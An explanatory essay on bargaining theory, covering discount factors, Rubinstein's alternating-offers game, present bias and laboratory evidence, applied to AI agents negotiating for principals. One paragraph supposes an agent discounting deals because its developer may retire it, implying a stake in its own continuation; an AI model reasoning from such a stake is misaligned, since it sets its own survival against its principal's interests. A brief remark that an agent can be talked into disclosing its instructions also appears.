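# How patience, risk attitudes and speed shift bargaining power toward AI agents

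## Surplus, disagreement and the alternating-offers game

Bargaining is the process by which parties who would all gain from a deal settle its terms. They all want an agreement but disagree over which one, and bargaining theory, a branch of economics, tries to predict how they will divide the gain. Much of the theory depends on traits of the bargainers: how much each loses by waiting, how each regards risk, how fast each can respond, and whether either can commit itself to a position. Economists developed the theory with people, firms and governments in mind. An AI agent, a program that makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or firm (its principal), may have different traits, some inherent and some chosen by whoever deploys it. To judge whether those differences would change how a gain is divided, we need to know how the theory derives each party's share from these traits.

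### Dividing 100 dollars

A woman owns a piano that she would sell for 400 dollars or more, and a man would pay up to 500 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off. The gap of 100 dollars is the surplus, the total gain from making a deal. A price of 450 gives each of them 50 dollars of it, and a price of 470 gives her 70 and him 30, so when they haggle over the price, they are haggling over how to divide the 100 dollars. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses a house sale to make the same point and adds that most negotiations are essentially about splitting a surplus.

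If the two never agree, she keeps the piano, he keeps his money, and neither gains anything. These zero gains are the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no deal is ever made. An outside option is the best alternative deal that a party can leave the talks to take. If a neighbour has offered the seller 430 dollars, she can walk away at any time with a gain of 30. In their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) distinguish three ways for talks to fail: a party may leave for an outside option, a chance event may end the talks, or the parties may go on refusing each other for ever. The three can leave the parties with different gains, and a model's prediction can depend on which of them counts as "no deal". In the piano sale, to begin with, neither side has an outside option and nothing interrupts the talks.

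The discount factor, written δ, is the value now of one unit received one bargaining round later. A seller with δ = 0.9 values 50 dollars in the next round at 45 dollars today, and a more patient seller has a δ closer to 1. The value of δ depends on how long a round lasts. Someone who loses a tenth of the value with each week of waiting has δ = 0.9 if offers come weekly and about 0.985 if they come daily, although the underlying discount rate (the speed at which value is lost per unit of calendar time) is the same in both cases.

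The other trait is attitude to risk. A risk-neutral party is indifferent between 50 dollars for certain and a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing. A risk-averse party prefers the certain 50, and might even take a certain 40 over the coin toss.

A party's bargaining power is the share of the surplus that it gets because of its traits and its position. Used this way, the term describes a result but doesn't explain it by itself, so saying that the seller got 70 dollars because she had more power doesn't tell us why she got that amount. According to Binmore and colleagues, economists long attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability", and even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, left it to psychological facts outside their model.

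### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash broke with that habit. His rule, from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, is that two rational parties settle on the available deal that maximises the product of their utility gains over the disagreement point:

maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities that a deal gives the two parties, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if there is no deal. When each side values money in proportion to its amount, this means equal gains in dollars, so the piano sells for 450: the product is 50 × 50 = 2,500 there, against 60 × 40 = 2,400 at a price of 460 and only 900 at a price of 490.

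Nash derived the product rule from conditions that a sensible solution should meet. The parties should not settle on a deal if another available deal would give both of them more. If their situations are mirror images, they should gain equally, which is how Nash expressed the idea that they have equal bargaining skill. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice. Each person's utility scale is also arbitrary, like a temperature scale, so doubling all of one party's numbers must not change the answer. Doubling can change which deal maximises the sum of the two gains, but not which deal maximises their product. Nash proved that the product rule is the only one that meets all the conditions.

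The bargainers' traits enter this solution through the shape of their utility functions, which reflects their attitudes to risk. The solution does not model offers, refusals or the passage of time.

### Taking turns

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed the haggling itself as an alternating-offers game. The seller opens by proposing a division of the surplus. If the buyer accepts, the game ends. If he refuses, he makes his own proposal one round later, which she may accept or refuse, and so on with no last round. Each side discounts later agreements, so a share x agreed after t refusals is worth δᵗx at the outset, with δ₁ for the seller and δ₂ for the buyer. If they never agree, both get zero. Delay is therefore the only pressure on them to agree. The survey by Binmore and colleagues explains this with Cross's 1969 observation that if the parties did not care when they agreed,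 they would not care whether they agreed at all.

To predict play, game theorists look for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium (a different idea from the same Nash), each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. This condition is far too weak here because it doesn't rule out any division of the 100 dollars. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006), a set of lecture notes, shows why. Suppose the seller always demands 80 dollars and refuses anything less, while the buyer always offers 80 and refuses to take less than 20. Neither can do better given the other's strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same construction works for 30 or 99.

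But if the buyer offers 75, the seller's strategy is to refuse and collect 80 in the next round, which is worth only 0.9 × 80 = 72 dollars to her today. She would rather have the 75, so her threat to refuse survives in the Nash equilibrium only because the buyer never tests it. Rubinstein used a stricter standard from the German economist Reinhard Selten, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which strategies must remain best replies at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out equilibria that rely on empty threats.

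Under this standard, each side offers exactly enough to make the other party indifferent between accepting now and countering next round, and this determines the split. Let the surplus be 1, x the share the seller keeps when she proposes, and y the share the buyer keeps when he proposes.

1. Suppose the seller is proposing. If the buyer refuses, he will propose next round and keep y, which is worth δ₂y to him today. He will accept δ₂y and nothing less, so she offers that and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y.
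2. Suppose the buyer is proposing. By the same reasoning he offers her δ₁x and keeps y = 1 − δ₁x.
3. Put the second equation into the first: x = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁x), or x(1 − δ₁δ₂) = 1 − δ₂.

The first proposer therefore gets

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

and the other side gets the rest.

With δ = 0.9 on both sides, x is 0.1 / 0.19, or 0.526. The seller keeps 52.60 dollars, the buyer gets 47.40, and the piano sells for 452.60. The figures check: if the buyer refused, he would be the one to keep 52.60 next round, and 0.9 × 52.60 is the 47.40 that he has in hand. (He is indifferent at that point, strictly speaking. If he were inclined to refuse, she could add a cent.)

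These three steps find one equilibrium without showing that it is the only one. Ray proves that it is by showing that the minimum and maximum the seller could get converge. The buyer can never get more than $100 when he proposes, and $100 next round is worth $90 to him now. He will therefore accept anything above $90, so the seller can count on at least $10 when she opens. A seller who can count on $10 next round will refuse anything under $9 today, so the buyer can get at most $91 when he proposes. Waiting for $91 is worth $81.90 to him, which raises her minimum to $18.10. Another pass raises it to $24.66, and it keeps rising towards $52.60. Her maximum falls in the same way, from $100 to $91 to $83.71 and on towards $52.60, so that is the only amount a rational pair can agree on.

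The buyer and seller agree at the first offer. A deal struck one round later is worth 90 dollars in today's terms, of which the buyer would get 47.40 and the seller 42.60. By offering him 47.40 at once, she keeps 52.60, which includes the whole 10 dollars that a refusal would have destroyed. If she offers less, he refuses and she loses the 10. His threat to refuse sets the price even though he never has to carry it out.

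Comparative statics, the study of how a model's predicted outcome changes when one input changes, explains why the seller comes out about 5 dollars ahead of an equally patient buyer. A party's share rises with its own δ and falls with the other's. When both have the same δ, the first proposer's share simplifies to 1/(1 + δ), which gives her 66.70 dollars at δ = 0.5, 52.60 at 0.9 and 50.30 at 0.99. Her advantage comes from what the other side would lose by waiting for its own turn, so it vanishes as that loss approaches zero. The split then approaches 50 each, which is the Nash bargaining solution. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that the game's equilibrium approaches Nash's solution whenever the pressure to agree becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from a risk that the talks will break down.

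### What the derivation assumes

A prediction this sharp, to the cent and without any delay, rests on strong assumptions.

Both sides lose something from delay. If neither did (δ₁ = δ₂ = 1), the formula would give zero divided by zero. The form of the loss also matters. Binmore and colleagues reported in their 1989 survey that there are many equilibria if each side loses the same fixed sum per round, instead of a proportion of what it stands to get, and that some of these equilibria involve refused offers before a deal if the sum is small enough.

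In this game, each side knows the other's preferences. The seller can offer 47.40 only because she knows the buyer's δ and that he would pay 500. Muthoo attributes most wasteful delays, including strikes and wars, to missing information of this kind or to attempts to commit in advance. When a party has private information, refusing an offer can be worthwhile because it shows the other side something that words alone could not.

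The model assumes that offers alternate at fixed intervals. This is its least natural assumption, since a buyer who has just rejected an offer has no reason to wait for the next round before making a counteroffer.

Neither side can commit itself in advance. Yesterday's offer isn't binding today, and a player who says "this is my final price" will keep bargaining if that would leave them better off. Following Thomas Schelling, who wrote on bargaining and conflict around 1960, the survey questions whether people can often make such commitments binding. It acknowledges that where they can, take-it-or-leave-it offers will be overwhelmingly important.

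Each party bargains for itself, so the δ in the formula belongs to the person who will own the piano or the money.

The derivation also assumes that only two parties are bargaining. With three or more parties who must all agree, the prediction is no longer unique, because almost any division can be an equilibrium if they are patient enough.

An AI agent could differ from a person on each of these points:

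- What waiting costs it. A person gives up evenings to a negotiation and gets tired of it, and a program need not, though its principal may still want the piano by Friday. This touches the assumption that delay is costly to both.
- Its attitude to risk. Where the cost of delay is the danger that talks collapse, this trait sets how heavily that danger weighs, so it touches the same assumption.
- Its reaction time, which touches the fixed interval between offers.
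- How easily the other side can read it. Its instructions may be open to inspection or hidden, and the other side may not know that it faces a program at all. This touches the assumption that preferences are known.
- Its ability to bind itself, for instance through a price limit in its code that it cannot change during the talks. This touches the assumption that neither side can commit.
- Its numbers. One principal can run many copies, each in talks with a different seller, and then the two parties are no longer alone.
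- Whose interests it serves. An agent can act on one δ while its principal lives with another, and the assumption that each party bargains for itself then fails.

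## How relative patience divides a surplus

In bargaining theory, a party is patient if it loses little by waiting, whatever its temperament. An irritable seller who doesn't need the money until spring is more patient in this sense than a calm one whose rent is due on Friday. The alternating-offers game quantifies this difference.

### Unequal discount factors

Suppose the piano seller has a discount factor of 0.99 per round and the buyer has 0.9. If she makes the opening offer, she keeps

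(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.1 / 0.109 = 0.917

or 91.70 dollars of the 100. If he opens, he keeps 0.01 / 0.109, which is 9.20 dollars, and she gets 90.80. A round of waiting costs her a hundredth of what she stands to get and costs him a tenth. He can't hold out for more, because she can refuse him at very little cost to herself and both of them know it.

Patience helps a party only relative to the other side's patience. When she makes the first offer, the same seller gets 50.30 dollars against a buyer as patient as herself and 9.10 dollars against a buyer with a discount factor of 0.999. Binmore and colleagues report that if one party becomes more patient and the other's preferences stay the same, the first party gets at least as much as before. This more general result does not require that the parties value money in proportion to its amount.

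### When offers come quickly

To compare two parties' patience whatever the length of a round, we use their discount rates. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rates of party 1 and party 2, and let Δ be the length of a round. Then δ₁ = e^(−r₁Δ) and δ₂ = e^(−r₂Δ). When Δ is small, e^(−rΔ) is very close to 1 − rΔ, and the opener's share simplifies:

- The top of the fraction, 1 − δ₂, is close to r₂Δ.
- The bottom, 1 − δ₁δ₂, is close to (r₁ + r₂)Δ.
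- Δ cancels, which leaves r₂ / (r₁ + r₂) for party 1.

Each side's share of the surplus is the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates. The split depends only on the ratio of the rates, so two parties who lose 1% and 10% a year divide the surplus the same way as two parties who lose 1% and 10% a week.

If the rounds in the piano sale last a week, the seller's discount rate is 0.01005 and the buyer's is 0.10536, and the formula gives her 91.30 dollars. That lies between the 91.70 she gets if she makes the first offer and the 90.80 she gets if the buyer does. With daily offers, the two figures narrow to 91.40 and 91.20. The gap between them, as a share of the surplus, is (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂). Halving the length of a round cuts the numerator to about a quarter and the denominator to about half, so the gap roughly halves.

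When she gets $91.30 and he gets $8.70, a week of waiting costs each of them about 92 cents, which is about 1% of her share and about 10.5% of his. If he had more than $8.70, waiting would cost him more than it cost her, and she could press him for a better price.

This advantage shrinks when the parties have another reason to agree quickly. Suppose the talks have about a one-in-ten chance each week of collapsing and leaving both sides with nothing. In the analysis by Binmore and colleagues, this risk adds the same amount, here 0.1, to each side's discount rate. The seller's share becomes (0.105 + 0.1) / (0.010 + 0.105 + 0.2), or about 65 dollars instead of 91. The larger the risk is relative to the discount rates, the closer the split comes to equality.

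### A fixed cost per round

Rubinstein's 1982 paper also covers bargainers who lose a fixed sum each round, however much they stand to get. Computing bills and a person's time are closer to a fixed loss than to a percentage loss.

Suppose the seller uses an AI agent whose computing costs 5 cents a round. The buyer bargains for himself, values his time at 20 dollars an hour and spends 15 minutes on each round, so a round costs him 5 dollars. If the agent makes the first offer, it gets the whole 100-dollar surplus. If the buyer makes the first offer, he offers the agent 99.95 dollars and keeps 5 cents.

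To see why, suppose the buyer can keep at most M dollars when it is his turn to propose. Waiting for that turn costs him 5 dollars, so if the agent proposes one round earlier, he will accept anything above M − 5, and the agent can keep at least 105 − M. Waiting costs the agent only 5 cents, so if the buyer proposes in the round before that, the agent will refuse anything below 104.95 − M, and the buyer can keep at most M − 4.95. Each pass through this argument lowers the ceiling by 4.95 dollars. Starting from 100 dollars, about twenty passes bring it down to 5 cents, the amount the agent would lose by refusing.

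The size of the cost difference affects only the number of passes. An agent whose rounds cost $4.99 would also take everything from a buyer whose rounds cost $5, whereas under proportional discounting a slight edge in patience brings only a slightly larger share. *The Bargaining Trap* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) traces the difference to how each kind of bargainer views an agreement that gives him nothing. A buyer who loses a tenth of his share per round loses nothing by waiting for a share of zero, but a buyer with a fixed cost per round would pay to reach even that agreement sooner.

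Rubinstein allowed only offers that divide the surplus. Schweighofer-Kodritsch also allows prices outside that range. The seller's side, which has the lower cost, can then charge the buyer more than the piano is worth to him, with no upper limit, because he can end the bargaining only by agreeing. If the buyer may quit instead of answering an offer, the seller's side still takes the full 100 dollars when it makes the first offer, but no more. A buyer who foresees this does best never to start bargaining, and then the seller gains nothing either. She would be better off if she could commit to a fair price beforehand.

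It is hard to believe that a cent of computing could decide who gets 100 dollars. Schweighofer-Kodritsch also gives a milder model, in which the buyer discounts proportionally but places some extra value on ending the haggling. This affects the price as if the surplus were larger. If both sides have δ = 0.9 and the buyer would give 10 dollars to end the talks, the seller's opening share is 52.6% of 110 dollars instead of 100, so she gets 57.90 instead of 52.60. With δ = 0.99 she would get 100.90, and he would pay slightly more for the piano than it is worth to him unless he could walk away. This model looks closer to ordinary haggling, and a person's dislike of haggling still moves money to the other side.

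### Being thought patient

So far each side has known the other's cost of delay. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, dropped that assumption for one side. Player 2 is one of two types, player 1 does not know which, and the outcome depends on player 1's initial beliefs. Binmore and colleagues work through a fixed-cost version, and the following figures fit their conditions. Each round costs the seller 2 dollars. It costs the buyer 6 dollars if he is in a hurry and 1 dollar if he is not, and only he knows which. The seller makes the first offer.

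| Seller's initial belief that the buyer is in a hurry | Buyer in a hurry | Buyer not in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Agrees at once, keeps 0 | Refuses, agrees one round later, keeps 6 |
| Between 37.5% and 50% | Agrees at once, keeps 94 | Refuses, agrees one round later, keeps 100 |
| Below 37.5% | Agrees at once, keeps 99 | Agrees at once, keeps 99 |

The buyer in a hurry pays 6 dollars a round in every row of the table. He gets nothing if the seller is fairly sure he is in a hurry, and 99 dollars if the seller doubts it.

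The thresholds come from the seller's choice between two prices. She can ask for 1 dollar, which either buyer accepts, or 6 dollars, which only a hurried buyer accepts. If the buyer refuses, she gets nothing and bears a 2-dollar cost. If p is the probability that he is in a hurry, asking for 6 dollars is better when 6p − 2(1 − p) is more than 1, which means p above 37.5%. Above 50%, she would also refuse an offer of nothing, and a buyer in a hurry would lose everything. She would refuse because on average she would gain by waiting a round and asking for 6 dollars.

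In the top row, the patient buyer has to show that he is patient. He refuses the seller's demand for everything and offers her 94 dollars, which leaves him 6. A hurried buyer would gain nothing by copying him, because the extra round would cost him the same 6 dollars, so the seller can infer that this buyer is patient. In Admati and Perry's (1987) model, which Binmore and colleagues also describe, the party who refuses an offer chooses how long to stay silent. In the same example, the patient buyer stays silent for nearly 17 rounds, which would cost a hurried buyer the whole 100 dollars. The silence costs the patient buyer about 17 dollars, but he then offers the seller nothing and she accepts.

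These results are less secure than the formula for known discount rates because they depend on an extra assumption about what the seller concludes from an unexpected offer. Without that assumption, many other outcomes are possible. Binmore and colleagues thought it premature to recommend any such assumption for general use.

Negotiators have long been advised to hide impatience. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024), whose laboratory experiments found a real but small advantage for patience, quotes a negotiation guide that tells its readers to "Be patient—and show it". Someone who needs a piano by Friday should therefore not mention the deadline. People often find it hard to hide their urgency, because a quick reply or an anxious follow-up message reveals it. An agent can keep the same pace and tone whatever its principal's situation, although it loses that advantage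 if the other side can talk it into disclosing its instructions. A buyer who learns that the seller is using an AI agent may also assume that the agent can wait indefinitely, even when the seller needs the money tomorrow. If the buyer acts on that belief, the seller gains as though it were true.

### Are AI agents patient by nature?

There is a simple argument that AI agents are more patient bargainers than people. A person who is tired, hungry or behind with the rent loses more by waiting. An agent has no body and no bills, so it loses less from delay and should get the larger share of the surplus.

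For a program, patience could mean the rate at which it trades a smaller gain now against a larger one later, as set by its training or instructions. Inspecting the program might reveal that rate, but not the actual loss from delay, which comes from continuing the talks and from getting the piano or the money later.

An agent does not get hungry or tired, and it gives up no free time to haggle. In the milder model above, a person's wish to be finished moved 5.30 dollars out of 100 to the other side. An agent need not make that concession, but it may still settle early if its developers trained it to complete tasks promptly.

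Each round of bargaining costs an AI agent a little money, and later rounds tend to cost more because a language model generally has to process the whole exchange so far before each reply. These costs hardly matter against a person whose time is worth dollars, unless the surplus is tiny. For example, ten rounds at 5 cents each would use up a gain of 50 cents. The agent's advantage largely disappears against another agent, because both sides bargain cheaply.

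The argument also assumes that an agent has unlimited time, which is often false. An agent sent to buy a piano by Friday cannot wait until Saturday, and one that its operator limits to ten rounds cannot go to an eleventh, even if it loses little by waiting through each round. The agent bears the whole loss from delay when it reaches the limit, and the other side can exploit this if it knows when that will happen.

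The prospect of being replaced by a newer model should make an agent less patient only if it wants results that no other agent would pursue. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that such an agent's developer will retire it. It should then discount later deals by a factor of 0.9 a month, or about 0.976 a week, because it may not be there to make them. That would make it a good deal less patient than the piano seller, whose discount factor is 0.99. If the agent works for a principal and its successor can take over the work, the principal loses nothing by the replacement, so the agent needn't hurry.

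An AI agent pays no rent, but that doesn't make it inherently more patient in bargaining, because the money goes to its principal. If she has rent due on Friday, a late sale hurts her as much as it would if she had haggled herself. The agent may well get her a better price by bargaining as though she were in no hurry, but that patience comes from its instructions or from concealing her deadline.

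The principal's own cost of waiting matters more in larger deals. At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting a day for 100 dollars costs little more than a cent, while each round of haggling costs the piano buyer 5 dollars of his time. Nearly all his cost of delay comes from the talks, so the agent has a real advantage over him. On a surplus of 10 million dollars, a day's wait costs a firm about 1,370 dollars at the same rate. An agent saves some of its negotiators' time, but the firm still bears that daily cost.

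## Present bias, and what experiments show about impatient bargainers

Many people mind a delay far more when it keeps them from something they could have now, whereas a bargainer with a constant discount factor treats every week of waiting alike. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* (2023) gives a stock example in which people routinely prefer 2 dollars in a year and a day to 1 dollar in a year, yet take 1 dollar today over 2 dollars tomorrow. This extra weight on immediate rewards is called present bias, and it can weaken a bargainer who is otherwise as patient as the other side.

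### Two discount factors

Economists usually model present bias with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds a second factor to δ. The new factor, β, is below 1 and applies once to everything that does not come immediately. A person who expects payoffs of u₀ now, u₁ next week, u₂ the week after and so on values them together at

u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

A man with β = 0.7 and a weekly δ of 0.99 values 110 dollars next week at 0.7 × 0.99 × 110, or about 76 dollars today, so he would rather have 100 dollars now. If he has to choose between 100 dollars in four weeks and 110 in five, β reduces both amounts by the same proportion, and he picks the 110. When the four weeks are up, he would rather take the 100 dollars immediately.

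An impatient man without present bias (β = 1, δ = 0.693) would take the earlier 100 dollars both times. He discounts every week of delay at the same rate, so he never goes back on a plan. The present-biased man discounts by only 1% for each week between future dates.

### An agent opens against a present-biased buyer

Suppose an AI agent sells the piano, with a δ of 0.99 per weekly round and no present bias, and the man above is the buyer. They exchange the piano and the money as soon as they agree. If he refuses the opening offer, his gain moves from today to next week, so his factor for the next round is 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693. The formula for the first proposer's share then gives

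(1 − 0.693) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.693) = 0.307 / 0.314 = 0.978

The agent keeps 97.80 dollars of the 100 and the buyer gets 2.20. Without the bias, the agent would keep 50.30.

The formula may not hold here, because Rubinstein's reasoning assumes that players' preferences stay the same from round to round, and this buyer's do not. Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2017), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, treated each bargainer as a series of separate selves, one for each round, none of whom can bind the next. He proved that if each party discounts the first period of delay at least as heavily as any later one, there is only one equilibrium (given ordinary assumptions about how they value money). The parties agree at once, and the split depends only on how they discount that first period. Quasi-hyperbolic discounters meet this condition, so present bias changes the price without delaying the deal when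 both sides know about the bias.

Delay becomes possible when someone minds waiting in the near future more than waiting now. In an example from the same paper, Od and Eve split a dollar, and Od finds the second period of waiting worse than the first. Suppose the surplus is 100 dollars, and waiting costs each of them 1% in the first week and costs Od about half in the second. In one equilibrium, Od makes a very low offer, Eve refuses, and they split the money about evenly a week later. Od can't do better with a decent offer, because Eve would refuse anything below about 75 dollars. She could demand 76 the following week, and Od would accept the remaining 24, since holding out would mean waiting two more weeks for an even split.

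### When the money arrives

Present bias weakens a bargainer only if refusing an offer delays a payoff that would otherwise be immediate. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* states more generally that the present-bias parameter β affects only decisions that trade an immediate payoff against a later one.

If the buyer and the agent haggle for one afternoon and complete the sale next Friday whatever happens, β has no effect. β also has no effect if they complete the sale on the spot and each refusal delays it by ten minutes, provided the buyer counts the whole afternoon as "now". But if the seller will complete the sale today only on her first offer, and each refusal delays completion by a week, β matters even though the talks resume five minutes later.

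The bias costs the buyer less in that last case than when the parties meet once a week. Kim and colleagues show that β enters only in the first round, because from the second round on every possible payment already lies in the future. If the buyer refuses, he can keep $50.30 in the second round, which is worth $34.80 to him today, so the agent must offer $34.80 and keeps $65.20. With weekly meetings the agent keeps $97.80, because both sides know the buyer will face the same temptation to take money now each time he answers an offer.

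Shorter rounds don't help the buyer if waiting for the next one still means getting the money later rather than now. They reduce the loss from δ but not the loss from β. If the parties meet daily and the buyer regards tomorrow as "later", the agent's share rises to 99.70 dollars.

### People who misjudge their own bias

The buyer in these examples knows he is present-biased. *Time Inconsistency and Learning in Bargaining Games* (Akin, 2005) also studies naive bargainers, who expect to be free of the bias from the next round on. Against an opponent with consistent preferences, a more naive player gets a larger share.

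In the weekly piano sale, a naive buyer believes he will hold out for an even split next week. That prospect is worth 34.80 dollars to him now, so the agent has to pay him that much, although it would have paid only 2.20 to a buyer who understood his own present bias. If the naive buyer makes the first offer, he proposes 49.75 for the agent and expects it to accept. The agent refuses because it can get 65.20 by waiting a week, and the deal comes one round late. Two naive bargainers never agree in this model.

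Akin's result depends on how the naive player predicts his opponent's moves, and here he does so by imagining himself in the opponent's place. In a four-round example from Akin, where the naive player makes the last offer, he would get $68.60 with these discount factors if he predicted this way, and $48.20 if he correctly foresaw the opponent's moves.

Learning can also cause delay. A partly naive player who keeps refusing offers may conclude that his self-control is worse than he thought. A time-consistent opponent gains by waiting for him to learn this, so no deal is possible before a certain date. The published version of *Time inconsistency and learning in bargaining games* adds that the players agree immediately if the naive player holds his initial beliefs firmly enough.

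### Cash today for a worse price

So far the parties have bargained over the size of each share. If they can also bargain over dates, a patient party can profit more directly from the other's present bias.

A woman with the same β and δ is selling her car, and an agent offers her 5,000 dollars payable next week or 3,600 in cash today. The 5,000 is worth 3,465 to her now, so she takes the cash. Paying a week early costs the agent's principal about 50 dollars and saves 1,400. If the agent had asked her a month earlier to choose between the same two payments, she would have chosen to wait the extra week for the 5,000.

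Present bias can also make a buyer pay too much. Suppose the piano is worth 500 dollars to the buyer today. If he can take it home now and pay in four weeks, he will agree to any price up to 743 dollars, whereas an unbiased buyer with the same δ would stop at 520. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* describes how present-biased people agree too soon when rewards come at once and costs come later, accepting deals that they would have rejected in advance. A counterpart who understands the bias can write terms that exploit it. Naive people don't foresee the problem, so they have no reason to guard against it.

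Present bias can also hurt the patient side. When the effort of bargaining comes now and the gain comes later, a biased person puts off answering, and a worthwhile deal may wait for weeks. The cheapest remedy is to change the immediate costs or gains. If a present-biased buyer would pay 10 dollars to avoid an evening of paperwork, the seller can get him to do it by paying 10 dollars on the spot, but she would need to offer 14.43 dollars if she paid next week.

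A person who knows about his bias can remove the temptation before talks begin, for example by insisting that no money or goods change hands until a week after any agreement. A legal cooling-off period has a similar effect. In the weekly piano sale, the delay would restore his next-round factor to 0.99 and his share to nearly half. Kim and colleagues ask whether biased people could gain by publicly committing to such a delay, but their experiment did not offer that choice.

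### A week or a month

Their experiment used the separation described above, with talks that take minutes and payments that take weeks. The players were 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, in 2018. In each game, a pair bargained over 50 dollars by alternating offers, with no fixed last round. Every refusal delayed each student's payment by either a week or a month, depending on a schedule assigned at random, and both players were told both schedules. After each refusal there was also a 25% chance that the game would end and leave both with nothing. Each student kept the same schedule for ten games against changing opponents and was paid for one of those games.

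Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except their schedules, so if the students on one schedule ask for more, it is probably not because they are greedier or more fair-minded.

| Pairing | Average opening demand, as a share of the 50 dollars |
|---|---|
| A week per refusal against a month, with payment the same day if they agree at once | Week 54.1%, month 52.1% |
| The same, but every payment comes a further week later | Week 53.2%, month 53.2% |
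| A week per refusal on both sides, but one student's payments come a further week later | Paid sooner 51.9%, paid later 53.3% |

The students in the top row behaved as the theory predicts, at least in direction. Those who lost a week per refusal asked for more than those who lost a month, and the difference was highly statistically significant. It grew with practice, and in the last five games the average demands were 54.7% and 51.5%. That gap of 3.2 percentage points ($1.60) was the largest between any two schedules in the experiment.

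When every payment came at least a week later, the averages were identical. Theory still predicts an advantage for the weekly students, because a month is longer than a week whenever it starts. However, among students who asked for more than half, the weekly ones did ask for significantly more. Kim and colleagues call this weak support, and suggest that the extra delay may have made the difference between the schedules less striking.

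The bottom row tests for present bias. Both students lose a week per refusal, so with constant discounting they should demand the same. With present bias, the student who could be paid today has more to lose by refusing, because her payment would move from today to next week, while the other student's would move from next week to the week after. The students with later payments asked for 1.4 points (70 cents) more. The difference was again highly significant, although it narrowed with practice.

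Fairness could also explain this result. An equal split pays one student today and the other in a week, so the student paid sooner might offer extra as compensation. Kim and colleagues doubt that this accounts for much of the difference. Few students who would be paid sooner offered more than half, and their share fell from almost 9% in the first five games to 4% in the last five.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting did not fit all the results either. Against the same kind of opponent, students who faced a month's delay per refusal and a delayed first payment asked for more than students who faced a week's delay and could be paid that day. If β and δ fully described the students' impatience, the first group should have asked for less. Kim and colleagues suggest that impatience may keep declining as payments move further into the future, but they treat this comparison as only suggestive.

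They also measured some students' patience after the games. Students who discounted the future less asked for slightly more, but the correlations were very weak. Offers depended more on what the opponent visibly stood to lose than on the proposer's own patience, which fits the earlier point that a bargainer gains by being thought patient.

### The pull of equal splits

About half of all opening offers in the experiment were exactly equal splits, regardless of the schedules. The average demand was 53%, and about three-quarters of the games ended with the first offer.

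Offering half may have been good strategy as well as fair. When weekly students bargained with monthly students, the monthly students accepted an equal split 95.5% of the time, so offering one was worth at least 23.88 dollars. Weekly students' earnings averaged 23.76 dollars, so they gained nothing on average by pressing for more, despite their stronger position.

Earlier experiments had found even less sign that patience affected bargaining. In 1989 Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth simulated delay by shrinking the sum after each refusal, at a separate rate for each player. Their players did not respond to the discount factors as the theory predicted. In 2001 Paola Manzini used real delays in a two-round game, where an agreement in the first round was paid the next day and one in the second a month later. She measured the players' discount factors beforehand and told each opener the opponent's. Openers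 largely ignored this information, and she concluded that bargaining had distracted them from time altogether.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly players could see who was more patient. A discount factor is abstract and hard to measure accurately, whereas "you lose a week and she loses a month" is easy to understand. Manzini's design also ruled out immediate payment, and Kim and colleagues likewise found little advantage for patience when immediate payment was impossible.

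A 2024 comparison of methods, cited by Kim and colleagues, tested the theory's bolder predictions. In it, 300 students in Oslo and Copenhagen played short games of two or three rounds, some with a shrinking sum and some with delayed payments. In theory, an opener should offer a patient responder most of the money in a two-round game, where the responder makes the last offer, but give away little in a three-round game, where the opener makes it.

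| Game | Predicted opening offer | Average opening offer |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking sum, three rounds | 16% | 43.4% |
| Shrinking sum, two rounds, less patient responder | 40% | 42.3% |
| Shrinking sum, two rounds, more patient responder | 60% | 45.4% |
| Delayed payment, three rounds | 10.9% | 44.5% |
| Delayed payment, two rounds, responder loses a month | 83.6% | 46.4% |
| Delayed payment, two rounds, responder loses a week | 87.0% | 49.5% |

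Making the responder more patient raised offers by about three points with either method, but only two of the four statistical tests for each method showed a difference. Kim and colleagues count this as a replication of their result on patience. The number of rounds made no detectable difference. An online version with a real week between rounds produced similar offers, but about half the players did not return and a program answered for them.

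Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited and indirect. Kim and colleagues cite work on bargaining with Mediterranean pirates and on millions of offers in an online marketplace, and conclude that it gives at best weak support to the idea that patient bargainers do better. The marketplace data also show many people splitting the difference between the last two offers.

### How large a gap

The 3.2-point gap between the weekly and monthly students is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. Kim and colleagues could not calculate exact predictions because they did not know how each student discounted. But if every student lost 1% a week and had no present bias, then with the 25% risk of termination, the factors per round would be 0.7425 for a weekly student and 0.7204 for a monthly one. The formula then gives a weekly opener 60.1% and a monthly opener 55.4%, a gap of 4.7 points.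 The termination risk keeps the gap small, as the risk of collapse did in the piano sale. If the students were much less patient than this, the predicted gap would be larger and the shortfall more serious.

The predictions fit the level of the demands less well. Predicted opening demands were 55% to 60% even for these patient students, and rise to 69% and 72% with β = 0.7. The students asked for 52% and 54%. In the short games, predicted offers ranged from 11% to 87%, but actual offers stayed between 42% and 50%.

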